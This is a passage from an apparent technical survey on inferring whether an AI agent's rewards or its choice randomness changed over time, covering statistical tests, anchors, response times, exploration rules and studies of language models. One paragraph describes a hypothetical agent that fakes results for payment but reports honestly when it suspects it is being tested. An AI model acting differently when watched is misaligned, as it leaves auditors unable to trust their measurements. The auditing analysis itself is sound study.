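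| 90% | 2.20 | 0.33 | 15% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.01 | 22% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.16 | 46% |

At 99%, an observer would need about 2,400 trials to get the standard error that 100 trials give at 60%. The formula also somewhat understates the standard error at the extremes. An agent that picks the preferred option 99% of the time has a 37% chance of picking it in all 100 trials, in which case the estimated log-odds are infinite. At 99.9%, that chance rises to about 90%.

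For detecting a change of reward of a given size at a known temperature, the standard error matters, and it is smallest when the agent picks each option about half the time. For estimating c, the relative error matters more, and it is smallest when the agent picks the preferred option about 92% of the time. Near-certain choices are bad for both purposes, and an agent makes more of them as its temperature falls.

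One remedy is to stop offering the option that the agent nearly always takes. At λ = 0.5, the agent picks A so often that 500 choices among A, B and C include only about 8 of C, and the standard error of B's log-odds over C is 0.38. If the auditor offers only B and C, the agent picks C about 60 times in 500, and the standard error falls to 0.14. Removing A does not change these log-odds for a softmax agent.

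Even quite large samples can give unstable estimates. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* drew repeated samples from its participant's choices between colours and fitted a softmax model to each one. The estimated effect of redness ranged from about 0.13 to 0.25. An auditor who treated two of those samples as data from different dates could have concluded that the temperature had halved, although both samples came from the same choices.

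Successive choices may also depend on one another. When each survey respondent answers R questions, Adamowicz and colleagues suggest multiplying the standard errors by √R, a cautious adjustment that counts each respondent as a single observation. The same adjustment divides a likelihood-ratio statistic by roughly R. If the 500 choices at each date came from 50 conversations with ten related choices each, a D_reward of 6.8 would shrink to about 0.7.

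### Pooling unlike situations

The test assumes that the choices at each date come from the same situation, or from situations that are modeled separately. An average of several softmax policies is generally not a softmax policy, so the log-odds of pooled choices may not be proportional across dates even when the log-odds within each situation are.

Suppose an agent chooses between a quick method and a careful one. The quick method is better by 0.5 in 60% of its tasks, and the careful method is better by 3 in the other 40%. At λ = 1, the agent uses the quick method in 39% of all tasks. At λ = 0.25, it uses the quick method in 53%. Its overall preference reverses, although only its temperature changes and it still prefers the same method within each type of task. At λ = 1, the agent often uses the careful method when the quick one is slightly better, but it rarely makes the opposite mistake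 because the difference in reward is larger. Lowering the temperature therefore mostly corrects its overuse of the careful method.

A reversal rules out a pure temperature change only within one kind of situation. The auditor should estimate log-odds separately for each type of task, then test whether the same factor c fits every type. Estimating them separately also guards against a change in the mix of tasks, which could shift the pooled shares even if the agent hasn't changed.

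The temperature may differ between situations. In the colour experiment, the same difference in redness was easier to see in some shades than in others. Adamowicz and colleagues cite evidence that the noise in survey answers depends on how complex the question is and how much effort the respondent has already spent. A single c still works if cooling lowers every situation's temperature by the same proportion. If it doesn't, the auditor can give each situation its own c, but each extra c uses up one degree of freedom. The test then relies only on comparisons within situations, so every situation needs at least three options.

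### What a pass or a failure means

If an agent passes the test, its behavior is consistent with fixed rewards and a changing temperature. Its rewards may still have changed, because an agent whose rewards were all rescaled by the same factor would also pass. D_temperature can't distinguish these cases either. It is named for the usual interpretation, but a value of 64 shows only that r/λ grew. If the sample is small, an agent whose relative rewards changed can also pass, so the auditor should report how large a change the test could have detected.

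If the softmax model is right, failing the test is more informative than passing it. The model is wrong for an agent that sometimes picks at random regardless of value, or that deliberately tries the options it knows least about. Either habit can make the log-odds change by different factors while the rewards stay fixed.

Even when the test fails because the rewards changed, the failure doesn't identify which reward moved. Log-odds that go from 2 and 1 to 4 and 1 fit two explanations equally well: the agent's reward for A doubled at a constant temperature, or its temperature halved while its reward for B fell from 1 to 0.5. Sawtooth Software notes that the Swait–Louviere procedure can never show that both the rewards and the scale differ. Once the relative rewards have changed, the two dates no longer share a set of rewards to use as a common unit, so the procedure stops before comparing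 the temperatures.

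## Using stakes and reference options to separate temperature from reward

An auditor can measure rewards at two dates in a common unit, even if relative rewards have changed, by assuming that one particular reward difference has stayed the same size. This difference is called an *anchor*, and the auditor can design the agent's choices to include one.

### Adding a known good to one option

Suppose an agent chooses between A and B, and the auditor adds m units of some good, such as money or points, to option A. If each unit is worth w to the agent, then

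log-odds of A over B = ( u_A − u_B + w·m ) / λ

where u_A and u_B are the rewards of the two options on their own. A negative m means that the auditor adds the good to B instead. The auditor repeats the choice with different amounts, plots the log-odds against m and fits a straight line.

The line has slope w/λ and intercept (u_A − u_B)/λ. Dividing the intercept by the slope cancels the temperature and leaves (u_A − u_B)/w, the number of units that the auditor must add to B to make the agent indifferent.

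| | Slope | Intercept | Price | λ, if w = 1 | u_A − u_B, if w = 1 | Picks A when m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 88% |
| Cooling only | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| Cooling and a changed reward | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 99.9% |

Without the added good, the auditor would see only that the agent picks A more often. With it, and if w is constant, the auditor can attribute a change in slope to a change in temperature, and a change in price to a change in relative reward.

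A changed price shows that some trade-off among A, B and the good has changed, even if w is not constant, but the slope measures temperature only if w is constant. For example, if the slope rises to 1 and the price falls to 2, the agent may have cooled to λ = 1 while its preference for A over B halved, or it may have stayed at λ = 2 and come to value the good twice as much.

The amounts should be close enough to the price that the agent sometimes picks each option. Before the change, the auditor could add 1 unit to B in 100 trials and 7 units in another 100, which gives log-odds of 1.5 and −1.5. The standard errors are then about 0.06 for the slope and 0.37 for the price. The same amounts would work badly for the agent in the last row, because with 1 unit added to B, it would have nearly an 80% chance of picking A in all 100 trials. Adding 5.5 and 8.5 units instead would bring the log-odds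 back to 1.5 and −1.5.

### Repeating a comparison that should not have changed

A simpler design has no varying amounts. The auditor picks one comparison whose reward gap should be constant and includes it at every date. Its log-odds are the gap divided by λ, so

λ after / λ before = (reference log-odds before) / (reference log-odds after)

Multiplying every other later log-odds by this ratio shows what they would have been at the old temperature.

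This resolves the case in which the log-odds of A and B over C went from 2 and 1 to 4 and 1. Suppose the auditor also offered a reference choice between D and E, with log-odds of 1.5 at the first date:

| Reference log-odds after | Temperature ratio | Corrected log-odds of A and B over C | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 4 and 1 | A's reward doubled |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 | The agent cooled and B's reward halved |

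Any error in the temperature ratio carries over to every corrected value. If the reference log-odds rise from 1.5 to 3, the ratio is 2, and 100 trials at each date estimate it with a standard error of about 0.47. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would require about 550 trials at each date. The reference options D and E must not be equally good, because their log-odds would then be zero at every temperature. For an entropy-regularised agent, D and E should also lead to the same later choices, so that a change in the value of entropy doesn't affect the comparison.

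An auditor can use several anchors to check each against the others. The auditor might repeat a choice between a larger and a smaller payment, one between a shorter and a longer wait, and one between a correct and a misspelled text. If the agent's log-odds go from 1, 1.5 and 2 to 2, 3 and 4, all three anchors imply that the temperature halved. If the first two double but the log-odds for spelling stay at 2, at least one anchor has failed. Either the temperature and the agent's preference for correct spelling both halved, or the temperature stayed the same and the other two preferences doubled.

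The choices fit both accounts equally well, so the auditor must judge which is more plausible. Anchors help most when different causes would change each of them. If a change in the agent's training could easily have affected its taste for money but not its dislike of waiting, then agreement between those two anchors is good evidence that neither changed. Agreement among three anchors that all involve money is weaker evidence, because a single change in the agent's taste for money could shift all three.

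### Why choices cannot validate the anchor

The auditor cannot detect a rescaling that includes every anchor, however many anchors there are. Stake and reference designs add new choices, but λ divides w and every reference gap just as it divides the other rewards, so no set of choices can show that the anchors kept their size.

In the second row of the first table, for example, a slope of 1 and a price of 4 fit both an agent with λ = 1, w = 1 and a gap of 4 and an agent with λ = 2, w = 2 and a gap of 8. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a reason other than the choices themselves to believe that w is constant. Whether the second agent's objective has changed in any way that matters is a separate question.

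### How anchors fail in practice

Money is an obvious anchor, but people usually value an extra pound less as they get richer. Hess models this by multiplying sensitivity to cost by a power of income. With a power of −0.5, doubling a traveller's income cuts w by 29% and raises every price by 41%. An analyst who held w fixed would wrongly conclude that the traveller had become noisier and cared more about every other quality of the trip. The analyst can catch this mistake by checking the intercept, which doesn't depend on w and so stays the same. When the intercepts of several comparisons stay the same and all the prices change by the same factor, the simplest explanation is a change in the anchor's value.

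Diminishing sensitivity also matters within a single test. Suppose m units are worth 2√m instead of wm, with λ fixed at 1. An agent that prefers A by 4 is indifferent when B comes with 4 units, and one that prefers A by 6 is indifferent at 9 units. The slope is about 0.5 near 4 units and 0.33 near 9. If the agent's preference grew from 4 to 6, an auditor who assumed a straight line would conclude that the temperature had risen by half and that the preference had more than doubled. Hess's remedy is to calculate the price at a stated cost, from how strongly the traveller responds to small changes around that cost. The auditor can also offer enough different amounts to see the curve. Cooling alone leaves the indifference point at 4 units, so an unchanged indifference point is still good evidence that this preference did not change relative to the good.

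A change in attention can also look like a change in the value of the good. An agent that overlooks the added units in half the trials responds less to them on average, which flattens the line. If it later reads every offer carefully, the slope rises even though neither λ nor any reward has changed. Its choices at m = 0 stay the same, whereas a lower temperature would have made them more consistent.

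A harder problem arises when the agent takes a high stake as a sign that someone is testing it. Suppose an auditor offers an agent larger and larger payments to make up better results instead of reporting its real ones. At first the log-odds of honest reporting fall as the payment grows. Above some amount the offer looks implausible, and the agent goes back to honest reporting because it expects that someone is watching. A straight line fitted to all the points would be too flat, so the auditor would overestimate the temperature. A later version of the agent that was quicker to suspect a test would produce an even flatter line. Keeping the stakes within the range the agent meets in ordinary work reduces the problem. A bend in the plotted points can reveal it, but an agent that suspects every offer equally would show no bend.

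### What happens when experimenters multiply the payoffs

The stake design also assumes that λ doesn't depend on the stakes. Experimenters can test this by multiplying every payoff by a known factor. If λ is fixed, all the log-odds in a one-off choice should be multiplied by the same factor. If λ grows in proportion to the payoffs, behaviour should stay the same, as it eventually does for the algorithm by Haarnoja and colleagues that adjusts its own temperature.

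Much of the evidence comes from games, where the standard softmax model is *quantal response equilibrium*. Each player chooses by softmax, given how often the other player actually takes each action. Suppose two players each press a left or a right button. The first gets 9 if both press left, 1 if both press right, and nothing otherwise. The second gets 1 if the buttons differ and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, perfect maximisers would press left 50% of the time as the first player and 10% as the second. Softmax players with λ = 1 press left 89% and 31% of the time. Multiplying every payoff by 4 while keeping λ = 1 changes these rates to 74% and 13%, much closer to those of perfect maximisers.

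McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested predictions of this kind in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000), using games with two actions per player. They found little support for the predicted effect of payoff size. A version of the model that allowed for differences between players fitted significantly better.

One explanation is that noise adapts to the stakes. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) proposes that stronger incentives make play less stable, which lowers the precision of choice (1/λ). Under this theory, rescaling the payoffs changes the precision but not the long-run behaviour. In a stake design, a temperature that rises with m would flatten the line at large amounts, as diminishing sensitivity does, but it would not move the indifference point.

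Even if noise does not adapt, estimates of λ depend on the units of the payoffs. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) studies games in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let it continue. It multiplies the payoffs by 250 in one family of games and by 4 in another, partly to make the estimated precisions comparable.

Language models respond to payoff size in stranger ways. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models each play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In each round, a player gets a lower penalty by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers multiplied the penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and collected 200,000 decisions.

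| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any factor | Highest | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 64 |

(The differences use unrounded rates.) Han and colleagues compare these results with the prediction for perfect maximisers, whose behaviour wouldn't change. A softmax agent would approach an even split between cooperating and defecting as the penalties shrank towards zero. Grok 4.20 instead mostly defected at the smallest penalties and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. In a one-off choice, no change of temperature could reverse a preference like this.

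The effect of instructions also depended on the stakes. At factors of 0.1 and below, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 22 percentage points *less* when prompted to be cooperative than when prompted to be selfish. At larger factors it cooperated 21 points more. Han and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they note that the story and persona in the prompt do not scale with the penalties, and that their design can't separate the size of a number from the way it is written. Either possibility undermines an auditor's use of stated points as a known good, because w could depend on how the offer is presented. The auditor should first check that the log-odds change smoothly and in the right direction over the range of amounts in the test.

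### A temperature that the operator sets

The operator of a language model controls part of its randomness through the *sampling temperature* T. The model assigns a score, called a logit, to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software divides the logits by T, applies softmax to get probabilities, and samples a token from them. If the model answers A or B with a single token, the log-odds of A over B are the difference between their logits, divided by T.

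An auditor who knows T can remove its effect. Suppose an operator lowers T from 1 to 0.5 and the log-odds of A over B rise from 1 to 3. Multiplying the log-odds by T gives a logit difference of 1 before the change and 1.5 after it. The lower temperature therefore doubled the log-odds, and a change in the model or its prompt multiplied them by a further 1.5.

Direct access to the output probabilities helps even more, because it gives the log-odds immediately, even for near-certain choices. Stake and reference designs then need only one query for each amount and wording, and they have no sampling error.

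Neither kind of access separates reward from temperature inside the model. If training increases every logit difference by half, the model's reward differences may have grown or its internal temperature may have fallen, and both changes produce the same logits. The correction for the sampling temperature T also fails when the model reasons at length before it answers, because T then affects every token of the reasoning and the log-odds of the final answer need not be proportional to 1/T.

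### Estimating a language model's sensitivity to expected utility

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tests whether an estimate of λ made from choices alone follows the sampling temperature. Helzner models the agent's choices as a softmax over expected utilities and estimates α = 1/λ. A high α means the agent reliably picks the option with the highest expected utility.

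Helzner fixes the scale by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. Helzner then proves that choices determine α if the expected utilities are known and at least one set contains options with unequal expected utilities.

Choices between lotteries with stated probabilities can reveal unknown utilities. With three outcomes worth 0, v and 1, the log-odds of choosing the best over the worst are α, and those of choosing the middle over the worst are αv, so dividing the second by the first gives v. In general, K outcomes require at least K lotteries that mix the outcomes in sufficiently different ways, and the choices must link these lotteries together. Without stated probabilities, beliefs and utilities are hard to separate. For example, an option with an expected utility of 0.4 could offer an 80% chance of something worth 0.5 or a 50% chance of something worth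 0.8.

Setting the range of utility to 1 normalises utility but does not anchor it, so Helzner compares values of α only within one design and does not treat them as absolute scores of rationality.

The conditions for identification are of little help in estimating how much data an auditor needs. In simulations with 50 choices, replacing half of the ordinary choices with stated lotteries narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by only 0.8%. Increasing the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 cut the error in α by 27%.

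Helzner then applied the method to two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the models chose which insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, they chose among gambles on urns, some with unclear contents. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five sampling temperatures. The table gives the estimated change in α for each unit of sampling temperature, with 90% intervals:

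| Model | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

For GPT-4o, the estimate moved in the expected direction in both tasks. On the urn gambles, α fell from 110 at a sampling temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5, so λ roughly doubled from 0.009 to 0.019. The fitted agent would pick the better of two gambles whose expected utilities differ by 0.02 90% of the time at the lower sampling temperature and 74% of the time at the higher one.

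The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are inconclusive. On the insurance task, the method could reliably detect only falls of about 36 or more per unit, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. An auditor relying on such an estimate could easily overlook a real change of temperature.

The estimated λ is also a different quantity from the sampling temperature. It was above zero even when the sampling temperature was 0, because the fit treats whatever the expected-utility model can't explain as noise. Each language model also wrote an assessment of every option before choosing, at the same sampling temperature, so raising that temperature could have changed the assessments as well as how consistently the model chose among the options.

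### Response times

People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this regularity to infer preferences without assuming that the noise has a softmax or any other particular form. It assumes only that each option's utility fluctuates around its true value and that a larger momentary difference produces a faster choice.

Without response times or any restriction on the noise, we cannot infer from choice frequencies which option has the higher average utility. In one example, a person whose attitude to risk varies from moment to moment chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The person takes the certain payment 60% of the time, but the gamble has the higher average utility because, when the person prefers it, its utility can be much higher than that of the certain payment.

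Their test uses the choices a person has made by each point in time. If the person has chosen option x more often than y within one second, within two seconds and within every other time limit, then x has the higher average utility. In the example, the fastest choices would all be of the gamble, so an observer using the test would not wrongly infer that the person prefers the certain payment.

This test finds the direction of a preference, but separating temperature from reward requires knowing its size. The link between utility differences and response time must therefore stay the same between dates. Suppose a utility difference of v always takes 1/v seconds to resolve. If we start with two identical agents, then halve one's noise and double the other's rewards, their choice shares will still match. But every momentary utility difference will be twice as large for the second agent, so it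 will respond in half the time the first agent takes. The fixed link provides a scale for utility that doesn't come from the choices.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) shows how to separate temperature from reward with the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions. Evidence for A over B drifts upwards at an average rate v, with random fluctuations, until it reaches b, where the agent chooses A, or −b, where it chooses B. A stronger preference means a higher v, and a more cautious agent has a higher b. Choices follow the softmax formula with log-odds of 2bv, so on their own they reveal only the product bv. If a choice of A is coded as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average response time is v/b, which together with bv determines both v and b.

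Starting from v = 0.5 and b = 1, three different changes would each raise the log-odds from 1 to 2:

| What changes | Picks A | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| Caution (b) doubles | 88% | 3.05 seconds |
| The variance of the fluctuations halves | 88% | 1.52 seconds |
| The preference (v) doubles | 88% | 0.76 seconds |

An agent that chooses more consistently because it has become more cautious takes longer to decide, while one that has come to want A more decides faster. Echenique and colleagues follow the usual practice of fixing the size of the fluctuations in the evidence, so an analyst using their method would describe the third change, a drop in those fluctuations, as a 41% rise in both preference and caution. Response times can therefore separate a stronger preference from greater caution only if the fluctuations have stayed the same.

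The model was fitted to 100 of each person's choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, and it predicted 40 more with an average error rate of 6%. Including response times improved the predictions and raised estimates of how much people value the future.

*ResponseRank* (2025) proposes using response times as a signal of preference strength when training reward models, and notes that strength matters especially when choice probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Response time is a poor guide to preference strength in language models, because a model that answers with a single token does about the same amount of computation whether the options are close or far apart in value. The length of a model's written reasoning might vary with difficulty, but an auditor would first have to show that changing the stakes affects this length differently from changing the sampling temperature.

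## How other exploration rules imitate a changing reward

Many agents explore without softmax, or use softmax with something added. If an observer fits a softmax model with a constant temperature to such an agent, the fitted reward changes as the agent explores less, and how it changes depends on the agent's exploration rule. In the examples below, A, B and C again have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 unless stated otherwise.

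### Epsilon-greedy choice

An *epsilon-greedy* agent usually takes the best action, but with probability ε it picks at random from all n actions, including the best one:

π(best) = 1 − ε + ε/n

π(any other) = ε/n

With three actions and ε = 0.3, the best action is chosen 80% of the time and the others 10% each, so the log-odds of the best over either of the others are 2.08. If ε falls to 0.06, the best action is chosen 96% of the time and its log-odds rise to 3.87. An observer who assumed softmax at λ = 1 would conclude that the best action's reward advantage had grown by 86%.

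The proportionality test doesn't catch the mistake. The log-odds between the two inferior actions are zero at both dates, so a single factor of 1.86 fits all the log-odds, and the agent looks like a softmax agent whose temperature fell. That description is roughly right about exploration, but the fitted rewards are badly wrong. They make B and C equally good and put A ahead by the same amount in every state with three actions, whether A's true lead is 0.01 or 100. An auditor who finds the same log-odds in situations with obviously different stakes should suspect this rule.

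Most changes of reward don't affect such an agent's choice probabilities. A's reward could fall from 2 to 1.1, or rise to 50, without changing any of them. If it fell to 0.9, just below B's, then B's share would jump from 10% to 80%. The softmax observer would infer that the gap between A and B had changed by 4.16, when it had actually changed by 1.1.

Adding a known good to one option exposes an ε-greedy agent only if the auditor tries enough different amounts. Suppose A is worth 4 units of the good more than B. At ε = 0.3, the agent picks the better offer 85% of the time, so its log-odds of picking A are 1.73 when B comes with 1 unit and −1.73 when B comes with 7. The line through these two points crosses zero at 4 units, which is the correct estimate of A's advantage. When ε falls to 0.06, the slope doubles and the estimate stays the same, exactly as if a softmax agent had cooled. But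 the estimate is correct only because 4 is halfway between 1 and 7. With 1 and 5 units, the auditor would have estimated 3. A third amount would reveal the problem. With 3 units added to B, the line through the points at 1 and 7 predicts that the agent picks A 64% of the time at ε = 0.3, but it still picks A 85% of the time because its choice probabilities change in a single step at 4 units.

Other exploration rules hide the size of rewards just as well. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that tries options at random for a fixed period and then commits to whichever did best. Its choices show which option did best but not by how much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for *no-regret* learners, whose average loss compared with always choosing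 the best option shrinks to zero. An observer who knows only that a learner is no-regret can work out which action is best, but generally not how good the others are. The proof uses a learner that always picks the first action. This learner loses nothing whether the other actions are worthless or exactly as good as the first.

### Softmax with random lapses

People sometimes press the wrong button or stop paying attention. A simple model gives a softmax agent a *lapse rate* ℓ, the probability that it ignores the rewards and picks at random:

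π(a) = (1 − ℓ) · exp(r(a)/λ) / Σ exp(r(a′)/λ) + ℓ/n

The table shows what happens as the lapse rate falls while λ stays at 1.

| Lapse rate | Shares of A, B, C | Log-odds, A over C | Log-odds, B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57%, 27%, 16% | 1.24 | 0.51 |
| 6% | 65%, 25%, 10% | 1.82 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 2 | 1 |

Between the first two rows, A's log-odds over C grow by 46% and B's by 71%. No single factor fits both, so an auditor with enough data would reject a pure temperature change and report that B's reward had gained on A's, although no reward changed. The auditor would need nearly 10,000 choices at each date to have an 80% chance of making that mistake here. With fewer, the auditor would usually not reject a pure temperature change and would conclude that the temperature had fallen. Wider gaps in reward make the distortion larger. With rewards of 6, 3 and 0, the same fall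 in the lapse rate raises A's log-odds over C by 84% and nearly quadruples B's.

Lapses give every option, however bad, a share of at least ℓ/n. An auditor can measure ℓ by offering a choice between a sensible answer and gibberish, because the agent should pick the gibberish in ℓ/2 of the trials. Subtracting ℓ/n from each observed share and dividing by 1 − ℓ then recovers the softmax shares. For A in the first row, this gives (0.566 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.665. The correction assumes that the agent lapses as often on absurd choices as on ordinary ones, but a person might pay less attention when the answer is obvious.

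### Thompson sampling

Under *Thompson sampling*, an agent has a belief about each option's average reward, in the form of a probability distribution. For each choice it draws one value at random from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. If the beliefs are independent bell curves with means μ and standard deviations σ, the agent picks A over B with probability

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

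where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The square root does the work of a temperature, but it differs from pair to pair and shrinks as the agent learns about those two options. If an option's σ starts at 1 and single rewards have a variance of 1, then σ² after N tries is 1/(1 + N).

Suppose that the agent's estimates for A, B and C stay at 1, 0.5 and 0 while it tries A 99 times and B and C three times each. If an auditor offers the options in pairs, the results are:

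| | σ of A, B, C | Picks A over C | Picks B over C | Log-odds, A over C | Log-odds, B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tries | 1, 1, 1 | 76% | 64% | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| After the tries | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 98% | 76% | 3.67 | 1.15 |

A's log-odds more than triple and B's double. To a softmax observer, A's reward would seem to have grown faster than B's, but the agent has only tried A more often and so become surer about it.

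With three or more options, Thompson sampling can even produce a false reversal. Suppose the agent is almost certain that A and B are worth 0.1 each, and estimates C at 0 with a σ of 1. C's draw beats 0.1 in 46% of choices, so the agent picks C most often, although C has the lowest estimate. If C's σ then falls to 0.05 while its estimate stays at 0, the agent picks C 2% of the time. An observer who assumed a softmax model would wrongly infer that the agent had come to value C less.

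An auditor can look for this pattern by adding a new option. An agent that has cooled is consistent about all its options, while a Thompson sampler is consistent about familiar ones and erratic about the new one. The auditor can also calculate the uncertainties, σ, from the agent's choices if beliefs and reward noise are both normal and the auditor knows the agent's initial uncertainty and the variance of the noise. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) point out in *Learning from a Bandit Learner* that σ then depends on which options the agent has tried and not on the rewards it received.

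### Upper-confidence-bound rules

An agent that follows an *upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) rule adds a bonus to the estimated value of each option and takes the option with the highest total. In the standard version that Guo and colleagues analyse, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent picks the option with the highest

estimate of i + √( 2 log T / n_i )

where T is the planned number of choices and n_i is the number of times the agent has tried option i. With T = 1,000, the bonus is 1.18 after ten tries, which is more than the whole range of rewards, and 0.37 after a hundred.

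Suppose A is better than B by 0.25 and the agent's estimates are accurate throughout. The agent picks B about 29 times in the first 100 choices and about 4 times in the last 100. A softmax observer would find that A's lead had more than tripled. In one sense the observer would be right, because the bonus adds a changing amount to each option's value. An agent that enjoyed novelty and received this much extra reward for it would make the same choices. Whether the bonus counts as exploration or as part of the reward depends on what the agent's designers meant by it, or on how the program stores it.

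The observer would be wrong about the randomness, though, because a UCB agent has none. Apart from ties, it makes the same choice whenever it has the same history of choices and rewards. An auditor who can restore the program to an earlier state can check this directly. The choices also depend on one another, because each time the agent picks A, it shrinks A's bonus and brings the next try of B closer. Because an untried option has an unlimited bonus, the agent picks any new option immediately, however unpromising it looks.

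### A temperature that follows the rewards

An automatically tuned temperature creates the opposite problem, because it can hide real growth in reward. The main example is the self-adjusting algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues, called *soft actor-critic*. One reason for tuning λ automatically is that the rewards an agent earns grow during training as it improves. The agent maximises its expected reward, subject to keeping its average entropy at or above the target H₀. The temperature λ (α in their notation) is the multiplier that enforces the constraint, and the algorithm adjusts it by taking small steps to reduce

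J(λ) = λ · ( average entropy − H₀ )

These steps lower λ when the entropy is above the target and raise it when the entropy is below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as the usual practice in modern soft actor-critic. A common target is minus the number of action dimensions, which can work because the entropy of continuous actions can be negative. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023) used a target of −18 to train an underwater vehicle controller with 18-dimensional actions, and reported that the scale of the reward no longer had to be tuned.

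λ cancels any uniform growth in the rewards, which helps the engineers but keeps an auditor from detecting that growth in the agent's choices. Choices may become more concentrated for a short period before λ adjusts, but an auditor who compares only January with March would miss this.

A change in the relative rewards still alters the choice shares, but an observer can mistake it for a different change. Suppose that only A's reward doubles, from 2 to 4. To keep the entropy at 0.83, λ must rise from 1 to about 2.3, and the shares become 69%, 19% and 12%. An observer who assumed that λ was still 1 would infer rewards of 1.71, 0.43 and 0, and would conclude that A's reward had fallen slightly and B's by more than half, when A's had doubled and B's had not changed.

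A change in the agent's situation can also change the temperature. Haarnoja and colleagues' automatic tuning constrains only the average entropy, so an agent can be decisive where one action is clearly better and random elsewhere, although *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes the method as holding entropy near the target "across all situations". Suppose an agent that always chose among A, B and C now spends half its time choosing among three equally good options, and that none of these choices has later consequences. The new choices have an entropy of 1.10, so the entropy of the old ones must fall to 0.57 to keep the average at 0.83. The temperature drops to about 0.61, and A's share rises from 67% to 81%. The agent would seem to have become keener on A to an auditor who watched only the original choices.

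Anyone with access to the training logs can avoid these errors by multiplying the log-odds by the recorded λ.

### Learning as a third explanation

A softmax agent that doesn't yet know its rewards chooses according to its estimates of them, which can change while the rewards and the temperature stay the same. Suppose λ = 1, options A, B and C always give rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the agent starts with an estimate of zero for each option, which counts as one observation. After n tries of an option with reward r, its estimate is r · n/(n + 1). Once the agent has tried each option once, its estimates are 1, 0.5 and 0, and it picks A 51% of the time. After many tries, the estimates approach 2, 1 and 0, and it picks A 67% of the time. These match the opening agent's shares in January and February, so a third explanation for those figures is that the agent was learning its rewards.

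In this example, learning looks exactly like cooling because the agent tried every option equally often, which real learners usually don't do. If the agent tries A nine times and B three times, its estimates are 1.8 and 0.75. Since the first try of each, A's log-odds over C have then grown by 80% and B's by 50%, which looks like a change in relative rewards.

An experimenter can separate learning from annealing by controlling what the agent finds out about its rewards. If the experimenter stops showing the agent its rewards, a pure learner should stop changing, while an agent that lowers its temperature on a schedule will keep changing. Telling the agent the rewards at the start should also remove most of the learner's change. Neither test rules out a change of reward, which could happen independently at the same time.

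Abdel Sadek and colleagues model learning separately from temperature. They point out that a softmax rule isn't a model of learning or exploration, and that it could describe exploration only if its temperature fell over time. Their learner has a fixed, known temperature λ and estimates that converge to the true rewards. To estimate those rewards, the observer counts how often the learner has chosen each action, takes logarithms and multiplies by λ. They prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero in one-off choices, and they prove a similar result for many states. An observer who assumes the wrong λ gets the scale of the rewards wrong. If the temperature is also falling, counts pooled over time mix the effects of learning with those of the falling temperature.

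An observer who ignores an agent's learning can fail to identify its reward function. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* simulated agents on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, so a blind guess would be right 4% of the time. After 181 journeys, an observer who mistook a learner for an agent with a fixed policy gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. Mistaking a fixed agent for a learner was about as bad. An observer who knew the agent was learning, but had some details of its learning rule wrong, usually did much better. In one case, this observer gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% over a wide range of wrong settings.

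A learner can reveal more about its reward than a fully informed agent. In the paper's simplest example, an agent picks between two actions, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana. If the odds are changed so that each action is equally likely to produce either fruit, an agent that knows this picks at random, whichever fruit it likes. A learner doesn't know the odds, so if it gets an apple and then tends to repeat the same action, it probably likes apples. Another test used four reward functions that all produce the same behaviour in an agent with a fixed policy. After watching 500 journeys by a learner with λ = 0.2 (β = 5 in the paper's notation), the observer was almost certain which reward function was the true one.

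On the grid, the learner was more informative than the agent with a fixed policy at λ = 0.5, but less informative at λ = 0.1. Learning by itself doesn't reveal the temperature either. If a learner starts from zero and averages past rewards, doubling all its rewards doubles its estimates, and doubling λ cancels this at every stage of learning.

### What a bandit learner reveals about its rewards

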